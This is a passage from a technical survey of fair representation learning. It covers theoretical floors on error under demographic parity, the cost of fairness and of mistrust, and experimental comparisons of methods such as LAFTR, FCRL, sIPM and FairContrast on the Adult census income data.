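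$$e_0 + e_1 \ge \Delta_{BR} - \Delta_{DP}$$

A data owner does not know this gap in advance, but no downstream classifier can have a gap larger than the statistical distance $\Delta^*$ of the representation. So for every downstream classifier,

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge \Delta_{BR} - \Delta^*$$

With base rates of 30% and 10% and a statistical distance of 0.05, the error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 0.15 for any firm that predicts income. A firm that predicts something else has a different lower bound, because the base-rate gap depends on the label, while the distance is a property of the representation and stays the same. The bound is zero when the distance is at least as large as the base-rate gap, as in the four-code example, where the distance is 0.25 and the base rates (50% and 40%) differ by only 0.10.

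Zhao and Gordon prove similar floors using two other distances, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger. These floors are weaker when the groups' representations are identical. For base rates of 30% and 10%, the Hellinger version gives a floor of about 0.017 instead of 0.20.

### The floor on overall error

Most papers report one error rate for everybody, in which the larger group counts for more. Let $p$ be the smaller group's share of the population, and let $e_s$ and $e_l$ be the error rates of the smaller and larger groups. Since $1-p$ is at least $p$,

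$$\text{overall error} = p\,e_s + (1-p)\,e_l \;\ge\; p\,(e_s + e_l) \;\ge\; p\,(\Delta_{BR} - \Delta_{DP})$$

Accuracy can therefore be at most $1 - p\,\Delta_{BR}$ when the demographic parity gap is zero. Gupta and colleagues use this formula as the ceiling in their area score.

Suppose a population has 700 men, of whom 210 are high earners, and 300 women, of whom 30 are. The floor on overall error is 0.3 × 0.20 = 6%. Someone who knew every label could start from perfect predictions and change only as many as parity requires:

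| Positive answers in each group | Men wrongly classified | Women wrongly classified | Sum of error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 0% + 20% | 6% |
| 20% | 70 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 10% + 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 140 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 20% + 0% | 14% |

All three predictors attain the lower bound on the sum of the error rates, but only the first attains the lower bound on overall error. It is correct for every man and gives a "yes" to 60 of the 270 women who are not high earners. If the office released these answers as a one-bit representation, the statistical distance would be zero, so an encoder can attain the lower bound too.

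The most accurate fair predictor thus makes all of its mistakes on the smaller group. These mistakes are undeserved approvals here, but they would be undeserved refusals if the smaller group had the higher base rate. Spreading the mistakes evenly, as in the second row, lowers overall accuracy by another four points.

### What fairness costs when labels are noisy

Nobody can predict income perfectly from a census form. Suppose the best ordinary classifier for the 1,000 people above is wrong about 15% of them. The theorem's lower bound of 6% on a fair classifier's error then doesn't prove that fairness reduces accuracy, because a fair classifier might also be wrong about 15%.

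Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, a preprint of a paper published in 2018, define the cost as a loss. It is the lowest error that any classifier can reach within the fairness limit, minus the lowest error that any classifier can reach without one:

$$\text{cost}(\delta) = \min_{f:\,\Delta_{DP}(f)\le\delta} \text{err}(f) \;-\; \min_{f}\, \text{err}(f)$$

This loss of accuracy depends on the prediction problem, not on the training method. It is zero as long as the limit $\delta$ on the gap between groups is no stricter than the gap that the best unconstrained classifier already has. Menon and Williamson prove that below that point the loss is a convex function of $\delta$, so each further equal reduction of the gap loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. Their proof allows random decisions and does not cover fairness measured as a ratio of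 the groups' rates.

Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, show how to calculate the lowest fair error exactly, for any number of groups and classes, when the classifier may use the sensitive attribute and may decide some cases by lot. With two classes the calculation goes as follows:

1. Give each person a score, the true probability that someone of that group with that record has a positive label.
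2. Choose a rate of positive answers for each group, and give them to the people with the highest scores. The resulting error is half of a *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the group's scores must move, in total, to become plain yes-or-no answers.
3. Among all pairs of rates within the permitted gap, choose the pair with the lowest overall error.

If the labels contain no noise, every score is 0 or 1, and for two groups the result under exact parity is again $p\,\Delta_{BR}$. With noise the answer can be very different. Take the four-code example, and suppose that a person's code and sex are all that anyone knows:

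| Code | Men | Share who are high earners | Women | Share who are high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 30 | 13% |
| 2 | 30 | 17% | 25 | 24% |
| 3 | 20 | 60% | 25 | 56% |
| 4 | 40 | 80% | 20 | 80% |

The best ordinary classifier approves codes 3 and 4, covering 60 men and 45 women, and is wrong about 47 of the 200 people. The most accurate way to equalise the approval rates is to refuse 15 of the 20 men with code 3. On average, nine of those men are high earners and six are not, so the number of mistakes rises by three, to 50. Accuracy falls from 76.5% to 75%, a loss of 1.5 percentage points. Reading the 5% floor on overall error in this example as the loss would overstate it. Noise keeps the loss small here because the men who lose their approval were already close calls.

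The loss in accuracy can be zero even when the base rates are far apart. Xian, Yin and Zhao describe two groups of equal size. Everybody in the first group has a positive label, while each label in the second is decided by a coin flip. Predicting a positive label for everybody is fair and has an error of 25%, which is the lowest any classifier can achieve.

Fairness can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. In one example, two groups are the same size and a third of each has a positive label. The features identify exactly who those people are in the first group but are uninformative in the second. The most accurate classifier follows the features in the first group and gives everyone in the second a negative answer, so its rates of positive answers are one third and zero, and its error is 16.7%. The most accurate classifier with equal rates gives positive answers to a random third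 of the second group, which raises the error by 5.6 percentage points to 22.2%. The gap in base rates is therefore not enough to predict how much accuracy will be lost on a dataset.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves a related result using a causal model of how datasets become biased. When test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a fair representation that removes sensitive information ordinary training would have encoded must harm performance. The proof makes no assumption about the type of classifier.

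### Why it matters whether the classifier knows the group

The 1.5-point loss assumes that the classifier can treat a man and a woman with the same code differently. Menon and Williamson also work out the best classifier when it can't. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that someone with record $x$ has a positive label, and $s(x)$ the probability that this person is a man. For ordinary accuracy and groups of equal size, their rule is to answer "yes" when

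$$\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;>\; \lambda\,\big(s(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fairness. The classifier breaks exact ties at random. The more a record looks like a man's, the higher the probability of high earnings it needs for approval. If the classifier's input includes each person's sex, $s(x)$ is always 0 or 1, and the rule sets one threshold for each sex. In the four-code example, $\lambda = 0.2$ gives a threshold of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. Men with code 3 are exactly at their threshold, so the classifier approves five of the 20 at random. This is the fair solution above.

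If the classifier's only input is the code, exact parity requires $\lambda = 1.5$. The rule then approves everyone with codes 3 and 4 and three quarters of the people with code 1. Only one in eight people with code 1 is a high earner, but women outnumber men there by three to one, so approving them raises the women's rate with the smallest loss of accuracy. The approval rate is then 67.5% for both sexes, and accuracy falls by 11 points instead of 1.5, to about 65%.

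Menon and Williamson relate the loss in accuracy to *alignment*, the degree to which the features that indicate a positive label also indicate the group. Fairness reduces accuracy more when alignment is high than when the label and the group depend on different features. In their example, records are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive above 0, and the sensitive attribute is positive above some other point $t$. As $t$ moves up from 0, the label and the attribute match on fewer records, and a classifier can meet stricter fairness limits without losing accuracy.

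### The cost of not trusting the user

The loss of accuracy that Menon and Williamson describe applies even if a single trusted party holds the data. If a data owner releases a representation, accuracy may fall further. *Provably Fair Representations*, by Daniel McNamara, Cheng Soon Ong and Robert Williamson, defined this further loss as the *cost of mistrust*, and their 2019 conference paper, *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, developed the idea. McNamara's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, gives the full proofs.

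A classifier's score is its prediction error minus $\lambda$ times the error it would make if its answers were used to guess the group. Lower scores are better, and the second error is subtracted because poor guesses of the group mean fairer answers. The cost of mistrust is the best achievable score from the representation minus the best achievable score from the original records. It is never negative, because a user with the original records could encode them and apply the same classifier. It is zero if the encoder only merges records that the best classifier on the original records treats alike. McNamara points out that this comparison is generous, since a user who never sees the sensitive attribute cannot measure the fairness part of the score.

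If the representation has the same format as the original record, a data owner can bound the cost:

$$\text{cost of mistrust} \;\le\; (l_Y + \lambda\, l_S)\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - f(X)\rVert$$

The last factor is the average distance between a record $X$ and its encoded version $f(X)$. The constants $l_Y$ and $l_S$ limit how quickly the probabilities of the label and the group, respectively, can change as the record changes. The owner can measure the distance without labels, which suits an office that does not know what its users will predict. But $l_Y$ depends on those unknown labels, so the owner has to assume a value for it.

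The thesis also covers *individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people get similar decisions. An encoder can break it by moving two similar records apart. If the encoder moves at most 5% of records by more than some tolerance, at most 10% of random pairs of people will get decisions that differ by more than the distance between their original records plus twice the tolerance. This holds for any classifier that treated similar people similarly on the original data.

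Finally, McNamara calculates how unfair a hostile user of the representation could be. The largest difference such a user could produce between the groups' acceptance rates equals the statistical distance. US employment regulators use the ratio of the rates instead, in the "80 percent rule", and the most extreme ratio possible depends only on the most revealing codes. In the four-code example, a firm that approved only code 1 would accept 30% of women and 10% of men. That ratio of one to three is far below 80 percent, even though no firm could produce a difference above 0.25. A representation can therefore look fairly safe on the difference, which is the measure most papers plot, and still allow a serious violation of the 80 percent rule.

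Whether a fair representation must lose more accuracy than a fair classifier depends on what the encoder can use. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) constructs representations on which every classifier satisfies demographic parity and the best one is as accurate as the best fair classifier on the original data. It does the same for each of two other conditions, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The encoder uses the sensitive attribute, makes some random choices and requires full knowledge of how records, groups and labels are distributed. This does not conflict with McNamara's result, because the data owner there has no labels.

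A classifier that must approve two groups at the same rate can be much more accurate if it makes some decisions at random. In an example from Agarwal and Deshpande, groups A and D are the same size. Everyone in group A has the same record, and three quarters of them have a positive label. Half of group D also has that record, and their labels are equally likely to be positive or negative. The other half has a second record and only negative labels. Without randomness, a classifier can equalise the approval rates only by approving everybody or nobody, and either way it is wrong half the time. If it approves a random half of group A and everyone in group D who has the shared record, both approval rates are 50% and the error falls to 37.5%.

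### Equalized odds

The base-rate floor does not apply to equalized odds, because a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes from earlier papers that rules requiring equal rates of positive predictions tend to reduce accuracy, while rules about error rates often reduce it little or not at all.

That is too optimistic in general, because real predictors are not perfect. In the four-code example, the best ordinary classifier approves a larger share of men than of women, both among high earners and among the rest. Even when the classifier can use the sensitive attribute, the most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds is to keep its decisions for women and randomly change some of its decisions for men until the men's approval rates in both income groups match the women's. This adds three mistakes among the men and lowers accuracy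 from 76.5% to 75%, the same loss as under demographic parity.

### When similar representations give similar error rates

Equal error rates for the two groups are another possible aim, known as *accuracy parity*. Zhao and Gordon show that fair representations can help to achieve it. Let $h_a$ be the best possible rule for group $a$ alone, and let $n_a$ be the error that even this rule makes, which they call noise. For any classifier on the representation,

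$$|e_0 - e_1| \;\le\; (n_0 + n_1) \;+\; \Delta^* \;+\; \min\big(\mathbb{E}_0|h_0 - h_1|,\; \mathbb{E}_1|h_0 - h_1|\big)$$

The last term is the share of people on whom the two groups' best rules disagree, measured in the group where that share is smaller. To prove the bound, Zhao and Gordon first replace the classifier's error in each group with its rate of disagreement with that group's best rule, which changes the result by at most the noise. They then use one best rule for both groups, which adds the last term to the bound. Whether the classifier disagrees with that rule is now the same yes-or-no test in both groups, and the rates of "yes" can differ by at most $\Delta^*$.

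An encoder trained for fairness reduces the statistical distance, which helps if the labels are fairly predictable and the same rule suits both groups, but may not help otherwise. The earlier encoder, which gives high-earning men and low-earning women the same code, has zero distance and zero noise, but the best rule for men is the opposite of the best rule for women. The bound is therefore 1, and a classifier that is right about every man and wrong about every woman reaches it.

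The bound can guarantee nearly equal error rates only when base rates are nearly equal, which is also when the floor on the groups' errors is low. If the groups' representations are identical, their base rates can differ only because of noise or because the best rules for each group differ. The bound's terms for these two causes therefore add up to at least the base-rate gap. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult, where men's and women's base rates are far apart, the difference between their error rates hardly shrank.

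### Theory from 2025 and 2026

No theorem that uses only the base rates can raise the lower bound of $p\,\Delta_{BR}$, because the altered perfect predictor achieves it. Recent theory instead accounts for practical limits, such as the size of the representation and the amount of data.

*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) limits both the size of the representation and how much it may reveal about the group. It measures usefulness in bits of information about the task, not in accuracy, and gives upper and lower bounds for representations that may reveal a little about the group. For exact parity, where earlier bounds existed, it adds new upper bounds and improves some of the lower ones. The upper and lower bounds meet in one special case under exact parity. Suppose a task has four equally common classes, two containing only men and two containing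 only women. Knowing a person's class gives two bits of information, one of which is the person's sex. A fair representation can keep at most the other bit, and can do so only if it is allowed to be large enough.

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025, revised October 2026) study what happens when a designer has only a sample of the population. They bound how far the designer may end up from any chosen point on the best possible fairness-accuracy curve, and find methods that minimize this worst-case distance. The methods depend on whether the designer already knows how the features are distributed. Because having too little data harms some groups more than others, they also work out how many people to sample from each group.

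## Experiments on census income data

In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000, and about a third of the people are women. A perfectly fair classifier must therefore misclassify at least 6.4% of people (the share of women times the gap in rates, 0.327 × 0.197), while ordinary neural networks misclassify about 15%. In experiments, the first gains in fairness lower accuracy only slightly. Zhao and Gordon removed most of the gap and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. The drop in accuracy also depends on the training objective. The main families of objective differ in how they measure the group information that remains in the representation.

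### Training against an adversary

LAFTR, the method of Madras and colleagues, has up to four neural networks. An encoder produces the representation, a classifier predicts the label from it, a decoder reconstructs the original record from the representation and the sensitive attribute, and an adversary predicts the sensitive attribute. Training looks for

$$\min_{\text{encoder, classifier, decoder}} \;\; \max_{\text{adversary}} \;\; \alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + \beta\, L_{\text{record}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

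The first two terms are errors, the third is the adversary's success, and $\gamma$ is the fairness weight. Training alternates between improving the first three networks and improving the adversary, with the rest held fixed each time. On Adult, Madras and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, removed the decoder by setting $\beta$ to 0, and varied $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 4.

The adversary's success is twice its balanced accuracy, minus one. For the best possible adversary this equals the statistical distance, so in principle LAFTR minimises prediction error plus $\gamma$ times that distance. In practice the adversary is a small network (eight hidden units on Adult) that is trained one step at a time, and its success may be well below the true distance.

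Earlier adversarial methods used cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which counts every person equally. Madras and colleagues show how this can fail when one group is small. Suppose 95% of people belong to group 0, and the representation is a single bit that equals 1 for 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. Group 0 is the majority even among people with a 1, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy guesses "group 0" for everybody and appears to find no difference, although the statistical distance is 0.37. Averaging the loss within each group first, as LAFTR does, solves this problem, but the resulting loss can be harder to optimise.

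For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and the average is over the four combinations of group and label. On Adult, LAFTR usually had the highest accuracy at small gaps when its adversary was designed for the fairness measure being plotted. At larger gaps the advantage was uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable adversarial training. LAFTR's gaps also depended heavily on which measure it was trained for. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018), which introduced MIFR, reports a demographic parity gap of 0.029 and an equalized odds gap of 0.244 when LAFTR was trained for demographic parity, compared with 0.125 and 0.074 when it was trained for equalized odds.

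### Variational limits on information

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, replace the adversary with a penalty that overstates the remaining group information instead of understating it. They use the *mutual information* $I(Z;A)$, which measures in bits how much the representation $Z$ reveals about the group $A$. It is zero only if the two are independent. With a label $Y$ to predict and an original record $X$, the aim is

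$$\max \;\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X) - \lambda\, I(Z;A)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fairness weight, and $\beta$ controls ordinary compression, meaning how much of the record the representation may keep.

Nobody can compute $I(Z;A)$ directly for a neural network, so Moyer and colleagues derive an upper bound in two steps:

1. If the encoder sees only $X$, then $I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X \mid A)$. In words, what the representation reveals about the group is everything it reveals about the record, minus what it would still reveal to someone who already knew the group.
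2. A decoder tries to reconstruct the record from the representation and the group. The worse it does, the less the second term can be credited with, which gives
$$I(Z;A) \;\le\; I(Z;X) + \text{reconstruction error} - \text{a constant}$$

The decoder receives the person's sex directly. An encoder that also stores sex is therefore penalized in the first term with no improvement in the second, so training pushes it to leave sex out. The trained encoder also does not need the sensitive attribute, which is useful in practice because an office may be unable or unwilling to collect it for new people.

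On the Adult dataset, Moyer and colleagues' method predicted income with 84.2% accuracy. An older variational method was equally accurate, and an adversarial method by Qizhe Xie and others reached 83.1%. Moyer and colleagues then trained an adversary to recover sex from each method's representation, and it succeeded less often with their method than with the other two.

MIFR uses a simpler bound. The representation $Z$ cannot contain more information about the group $A$ than about the whole record $X$, so $I(Z;A) \le I(Z;X)$, and penalising $I(Z;X)$ limits both. But this also penalises information about education or working hours that is unrelated to sex, so MIFR adds an adversary.

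### Why FCRL rewards information about the label given the group

Gupta and colleagues call their method FCRL, for Fair Contrastive Representation Learner. They argue that the first term in Moyer and colleagues' objective conflicts with the last. In Adult, men are nearly three times as likely as women to be high earners, so sex alone helps to predict income. An encoder that revealed only sex would score about 0.04 bits on $I(Z;Y)$, out of the 0.80 bits needed to know everyone's label. The first term would therefore reward the encoder for revealing sex, while the last would penalise it.

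FCRL therefore maximises

$$I(Z;Y \mid A) - \beta\, I(Z;A)$$

where $\beta$ is now the fairness weight. The first term measures how much the representation adds for someone who already knows the person's sex. An encoder that passed on only sex would earn nothing. In the code, this change is small: during training, the classifier receives the sensitive attribute alongside the representation, so it has no need to find sex in the representation.

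Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the conditional term. Suppose a high value of some feature goes with high income among men and low income among women. A representation consisting of that feature could score perfectly on this term, because a classifier that also knows the person's sex can predict income from it. But a firm that receives only the representation could be unable to predict income. Gupta and colleagues justify using the term by its results.

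FCRL bases its penalty on the same identity that Moyer and colleagues use, but it does not use a decoder. For each record in a training batch, a scoring function compares the record with its own code and with the codes of other people of the same sex. The more reliably the record's own code gets a high score, the more information the representation must preserve about the record. Because all the candidates have the same sex, storing sex in the code does not help identify the right one. This *contrastive* estimate avoids modeling how every column of a census record is distributed.

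Gupta and colleagues also prove that a small $I(Z;A)$ guarantees a small demographic parity gap for every downstream classifier. But for groups of the sizes in Adult, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 under their formula requires $I(Z;A)$ to be below about 0.0016 bits, whereas a representation that fully revealed sex would have an $I(Z;A)$ of 0.91 bits. Their proof uses the distance without the factor of one half, and including it would raise the limit to about 0.006 bits. The guarantee also does not cover their trained encoders, because they found that doubling the weight on the contrastive term worked better, and with that change the penalty is no longer an upper bound on $I(Z;A)$.

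### Distance between the groups' distributions

A fourth approach penalises a distance between the two groups' representations. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, minimise

$$L + \lambda\, d, \qquad d = \max_{\theta,\,\mu} \Big|\mathbb{E}_0\,\sigma(\theta^\top Z + \mu) - \mathbb{E}_1\,\sigma(\theta^\top Z + \mu)\Big|$$

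Here $\lambda$ is the fairness weight, $\mathbb{E}_0$ and $\mathbb{E}_1$ are averages over the two groups, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. $L$ is the prediction error, or the reconstruction error when the encoder has no labels. The distance $d$ resembles the statistical distance but allows only single sigmoid units as tests. Kim and colleagues call the method sIPM.

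In the earlier two-prototype example, the averages agree but the statistical distance is 1. A steep sigmoid gives a difference of 0.5, because it can separate one half of the women from the men but not both halves at once.

Despite this limitation, Kim and colleagues prove that $d$ is zero only when the two distributions are identical. When $d$ is small but not zero, it limits how far the groups' average scores can differ. For very smooth predictors, the limit is proportional to $d$. For predictors that a shallow neural network can approximate well, it is proportional to the cube root of $d$, so reducing the limit to a tenth requires reducing $d$ to a thousandth. The theorems do not give the constants of proportionality, and they concern average scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, so they provide no numerical guarantee for the gap that most papers plot.

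The main benefit of sIPM on the Adult dataset was stability, as its results varied smoothly with the fairness weight. When Kim and colleagues trained LAFTR with Adam, a common optimiser, its trade-off curve changed considerably with the learning rate, and many fairness weights produced poor models. sIPM's trade-off curve was also better than LAFTR's and about as good as those of two methods that train a fair classifier directly.

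### Zhao and Gordon's experiment

The clearest numbers for adversarial training on Adult come from Zhao and Gordon. They trained a network on records of 30,162 people and tested it on 15,060, with 114 input columns after converting categories to numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 500, 200 and 100 units and predicted income. The adversary predicted sex from the last hidden layer, using 50 hidden units of its own. They changed only the adversary's weight and kept the learning rate, optimiser, batch size and length of training fixed.

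The table also includes the theoretical lower bound on the sum of the groups' errors, which is the base-rate gap of 0.197 minus the demographic parity gap.

| Adversary weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Floor on the sum | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.008 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.007 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.084 | 0.113 |
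| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.169 | 0.028 |

A weight of 0.1 had no effect on the gap. Raising it to 5 cut the gap by 83%, to 0.032, while the error rose by 0.9 percentage points compared with no adversary. The next increase, to 50, raised the error by another 3.5 points and lowered the gap by only 0.004.

The results agree with the theory, as Zhao and Gordon conclude, but they are a weak test of it. Even with no adversary, the groups' errors add up to 0.275, above the theorem's minimum of 0.197 for a perfectly fair classifier. The network could therefore have reached a gap of zero with no extra errors without contradicting the theorem. The rise from 0.275 to 0.295 reflects something beyond the base rates, such as how well the features predict income for each sex or how well the training worked.

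The experiment also differs from the protocol for testing a representation, because the income predictor was trained together with the hidden layers. The gaps were measured only for that predictor. A firm that trained its own classifier on the last hidden layer might get a larger gap.

### The bend in the curve

Up to a weight of 5, each reduction of 0.01 in the gap raised the error by about 0.06 percentage points on average. In the last step, the error rose by almost 9 percentage points per 0.01 reduction, about 150 times as much. Some increase in this rate is consistent with Menon and Williamson's proof that the loss is convex.

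But the best possible curve cannot bend this sharply here. If the model with a weight of 5 gives a random eighth of people the answer "no" regardless of their records, the gap falls to 0.028, the same as with a weight of 50, but the error is 17.6% instead of 20.1%. So at least 2.5 of the 3.5 extra percentage points of error come from the training method rather than from any conflict between fairness and accuracy.

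The errors within each group also suggest that training went wrong. With a weight of 50, the network misclassified 12.4% of women, a figure calculated from the sum and difference of the group errors that Zhao and Gordon report. The adversary's term had become so large that the network did worse on women than a classifier that predicted a low income for all of them, which would have been wrong for only 11.3%.

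The last reduction in the gap, from 0.032 to 0.028, may be noise. On a test set of this size, the gap has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.01, more than twice that reduction. Zhao and Gordon report one figure per setting, without the spread between training runs, and four weights are too few to show where the trade-off curve bends. The experiment is good evidence that the gap on Adult can fall to about 0.03 with little loss of accuracy, but it provides little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost in reducing the gap from there to zero.

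### FCRL against its baselines

Gupta and colleagues compared FCRL with LAFTR, MIFR, Moyer and colleagues' method (which they call CVIB), and two more adversarial methods: Adversarial Forgetting and MaxEnt-ARL. MaxEnt-ARL trains the encoder to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible. The table gives the normalised area over the parity-accuracy curve on Adult for five kinds of downstream classifier, where higher is better.

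| Method | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Network, 1 hidden layer | Network, 2 hidden layers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRL | 0.309 | 0.327 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.303 |
| MIFR | 0.221 | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
| CVIB | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.166 |
| LAFTR | 0.235 | 0.264 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.089 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
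| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.025 |

FCRL scored highest with every classifier. It reached roughly two thirds of the realistic maximum of about 0.45, while LAFTR reached about a third with the one-layer network.

The methods also differed in which gaps they could reach:

- FCRL covered the range from small gaps to large ones as its single fairness weight varied.
- MIFR was competitive at small gaps but could not reach higher accuracy when a larger gap was acceptable. Gupta and colleagues blame its loose bound, which removes useful information along with the group.
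- CVIB moved steadily along a curve of lower accuracy, though with weak compression it did not reach small gaps.
- LAFTR produced a few models with small gaps, but only when the downstream classifier was logistic regression or a support vector machine.
- MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting never reached small gaps, and some of their models had larger gaps than a network trained with no regard to fairness.

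Gupta and colleagues ran two further experiments, each changing one part of FCRL. With the original term, $I(Z;Y \mid A)$, the gap dropped sharply for a slight loss of accuracy. When they replaced it with $I(Z;Y)$, the gap still fell, but accuracy fell much more. This supports their argument that the two parts of the older objective conflict. When they replaced the contrastive estimate with a decoder that reconstructs the record, the representations kept high accuracy but also large gaps. Reconstructing a record well requires preserving most of it, including columns that reveal sex.

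The trade-off curve can also be drawn with less training. Training 30 encoders from scratch took 6,000 passes through the data. Training one encoder and then adjusting it in small steps, with 20 more passes for each new fairness weight, took 780 passes in total and gave equally good results.

### Who ran the baselines

In nearly all these comparisons, the researchers who proposed a method also trained the methods it was compared with. Kim and colleagues say they ran every baseline themselves. Gupta and colleagues used the published code for LAFTR and MIFR but wrote their own versions of the other three methods. They also chose the range of weights for CVIB and Adversarial Forgetting because the original papers gave none.

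Madras and colleagues trained LAFTR for 1,000 passes through the data and used validation data to pick the best saved model, while Gupta and colleagues trained all methods for 200 passes. Because LAFTR's training is unstable, this difference could account for part of its low score. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, which introduced MIFR, reported that it performed only about as well as LAFTR when MIFR was also given the labels. In Gupta and colleagues' test with a one-layer network, however, MIFR scored 0.251 and LAFTR 0.155, even though MIFR learned its representation without labels. FCRL did use labels, which may explain some of its lead over MIFR.

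Moyer and colleagues followed the published design of Xie's adversarial method as closely as they could but did not reproduce its reported results. Sex was much easier to recover from their version of the representation. They suggest that they may have accidentally built a stronger adversary. In an earlier draft of their paper, the baseline looked even worse because its training had not converged.

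There is less reason to suspect that FCRL outperformed CVIB and Adversarial Forgetting because those baselines were neglected. Greg Ver Steeg is an author of all three papers, and Moyer and colleagues thank Umang Gupta for correcting an error in their method. FCRL's ranking above its own group's earlier work is therefore more convincing than the size of its lead over LAFTR.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

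Adult remained a standard test for new methods. *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (2025) describes a variational method that learns a flexible distribution for the codes instead of fixing a simple one in advance. On Adult, the method reached a gap near zero while keeping its accuracy. It was also more accurate than FCRL, CVIB, LAFTR and a more recent variational method, VAUB, at the same gap.

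Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025), in *FairContrast*, report a much more striking result. Their method has no explicit penalty for unfairness. It minimises

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{contrast}}$$

where the contrastive loss pulls the codes of paired people together and pushes other codes apart. Fairness comes from the choice of pairs. Each high-earning man gets a randomly chosen high-earning woman as a partner, and everyone else gets a partner of the same sex and income class. The weight $\alpha$ applies to the prediction error, so the method has no fairness weight in the usual sense. A supervised version pushes apart only people with different labels, while the other version pushes apart everyone who is not a pair.

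| Method | Accuracy on Adult | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.5% | 0.186 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 84.1% | 0.164 |
| FCRL | 83.3% | 0.160 |
| CVIB | 81.3% | 0.135 |
| FairContrast, unsupervised | 84.4% | 0.120 |
| FairContrast, supervised | 84.4% | 0.026 |

The supervised version removed 86% of the gap and lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's network lost nine times as much accuracy for a similar reduction. If the result holds up, the gap on Adult can be reduced to about 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy.

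This comparison is limited because the table gives only one point per method, and the points lie at very different gaps. It does not show how accurate FCRL would be at a gap of 0.026, and FCRL could not have achieved its area in Gupta and colleagues' tests if it only worked at gaps around 0.16. Tayebi and colleagues' plots are more informative, and in them the supervised version has the highest accuracy at gaps up to 0.075. But its encoder and classifier train together, so the results apply mainly to cooperative users.

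The size of the improvement is also surprising. Narrowing the gap by 0.16 means changing the decision for at least 5% of all people, even if every change affects the smaller group. For accuracy to fall by only 0.1 points, almost half of those changes must correct a mistake. An ordinary network would therefore have to make many correctable mistakes, and correcting them would have to narrow the gap.

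The theory in *FairContrast* does not explain the result. Tayebi and colleagues derive

$$I(Z;Z^+) = I(Z;Y) + (1-\pi)\, I(Z;A \mid Y)$$

where $Z^+$ is the partner's code and $\pi$ is the share of pairs that cross the groups. Training maximises the left-hand side. They conclude that it suppresses information about the group among people with the same label, but their theorem has a minus sign where this equation has a plus. As derived, the objective rewards that information, and crossing more pairs only makes the reward smaller. The method may still work, but the evidence for it is the experiment alone, and an independent replication would be worth more than another comparison by its inventors.

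### One label and one attribute

The encoders in LAFTR, FCRL and FairContrast were all trained with income labels, and the downstream classifiers on Adult then predicted income again. The harder case is an encoder trained without these labels, which Kim and colleagues tested on ACSIncome, the newer census dataset. An ordinary network on the original records had 71.6% accuracy and a gap of 0.135. Accuracy was 69.5% and the gap 0.017 with sIPM, compared with 69.4% and 0.027 with LAFTR. The accuracy loss of about two points is larger than in Zhao and Gordon's experiment, but the data and networks differ too much to attribute the difference to the missing labels.

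Several objectives achieve large early reductions in disparity for a small loss of accuracy, but nearly always when the task is predicting income, and usually when the protected attribute is sex. Researchers who need a different kind of label tend to use the same records. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), which studies predicting numbers instead of classes, still uses the Adult dataset, with age as the target. A trade-off curve for income cannot be carried over to such a task, because the base rates, the relevant features and their overlap with sex all change with the label, even when the people are the same.

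## The same method on different datasets

Balunović and colleagues trained Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF) on five of the standard datasets. The method lost little accuracy on Law School and a great deal on Communities and Crime. The researchers attribute the difference to how strongly the label and the sensitive attribute are correlated. Base rates support this explanation for Crime but are much less informative about the other four datasets.

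### One invertible encoder per group

A *normalizing flow* is an invertible neural network built so that it is easy to calculate how much it stretches or squeezes the space around each point. Balunović (2022), in *Encoding Sensitive Data with Guarantees*, describes FNF as learning one invertible encoder for each group. If the attribute is sex, $f_0$ encodes men's records and $f_1$ encodes women's, so the data owner must know a person's sex to encode their record.

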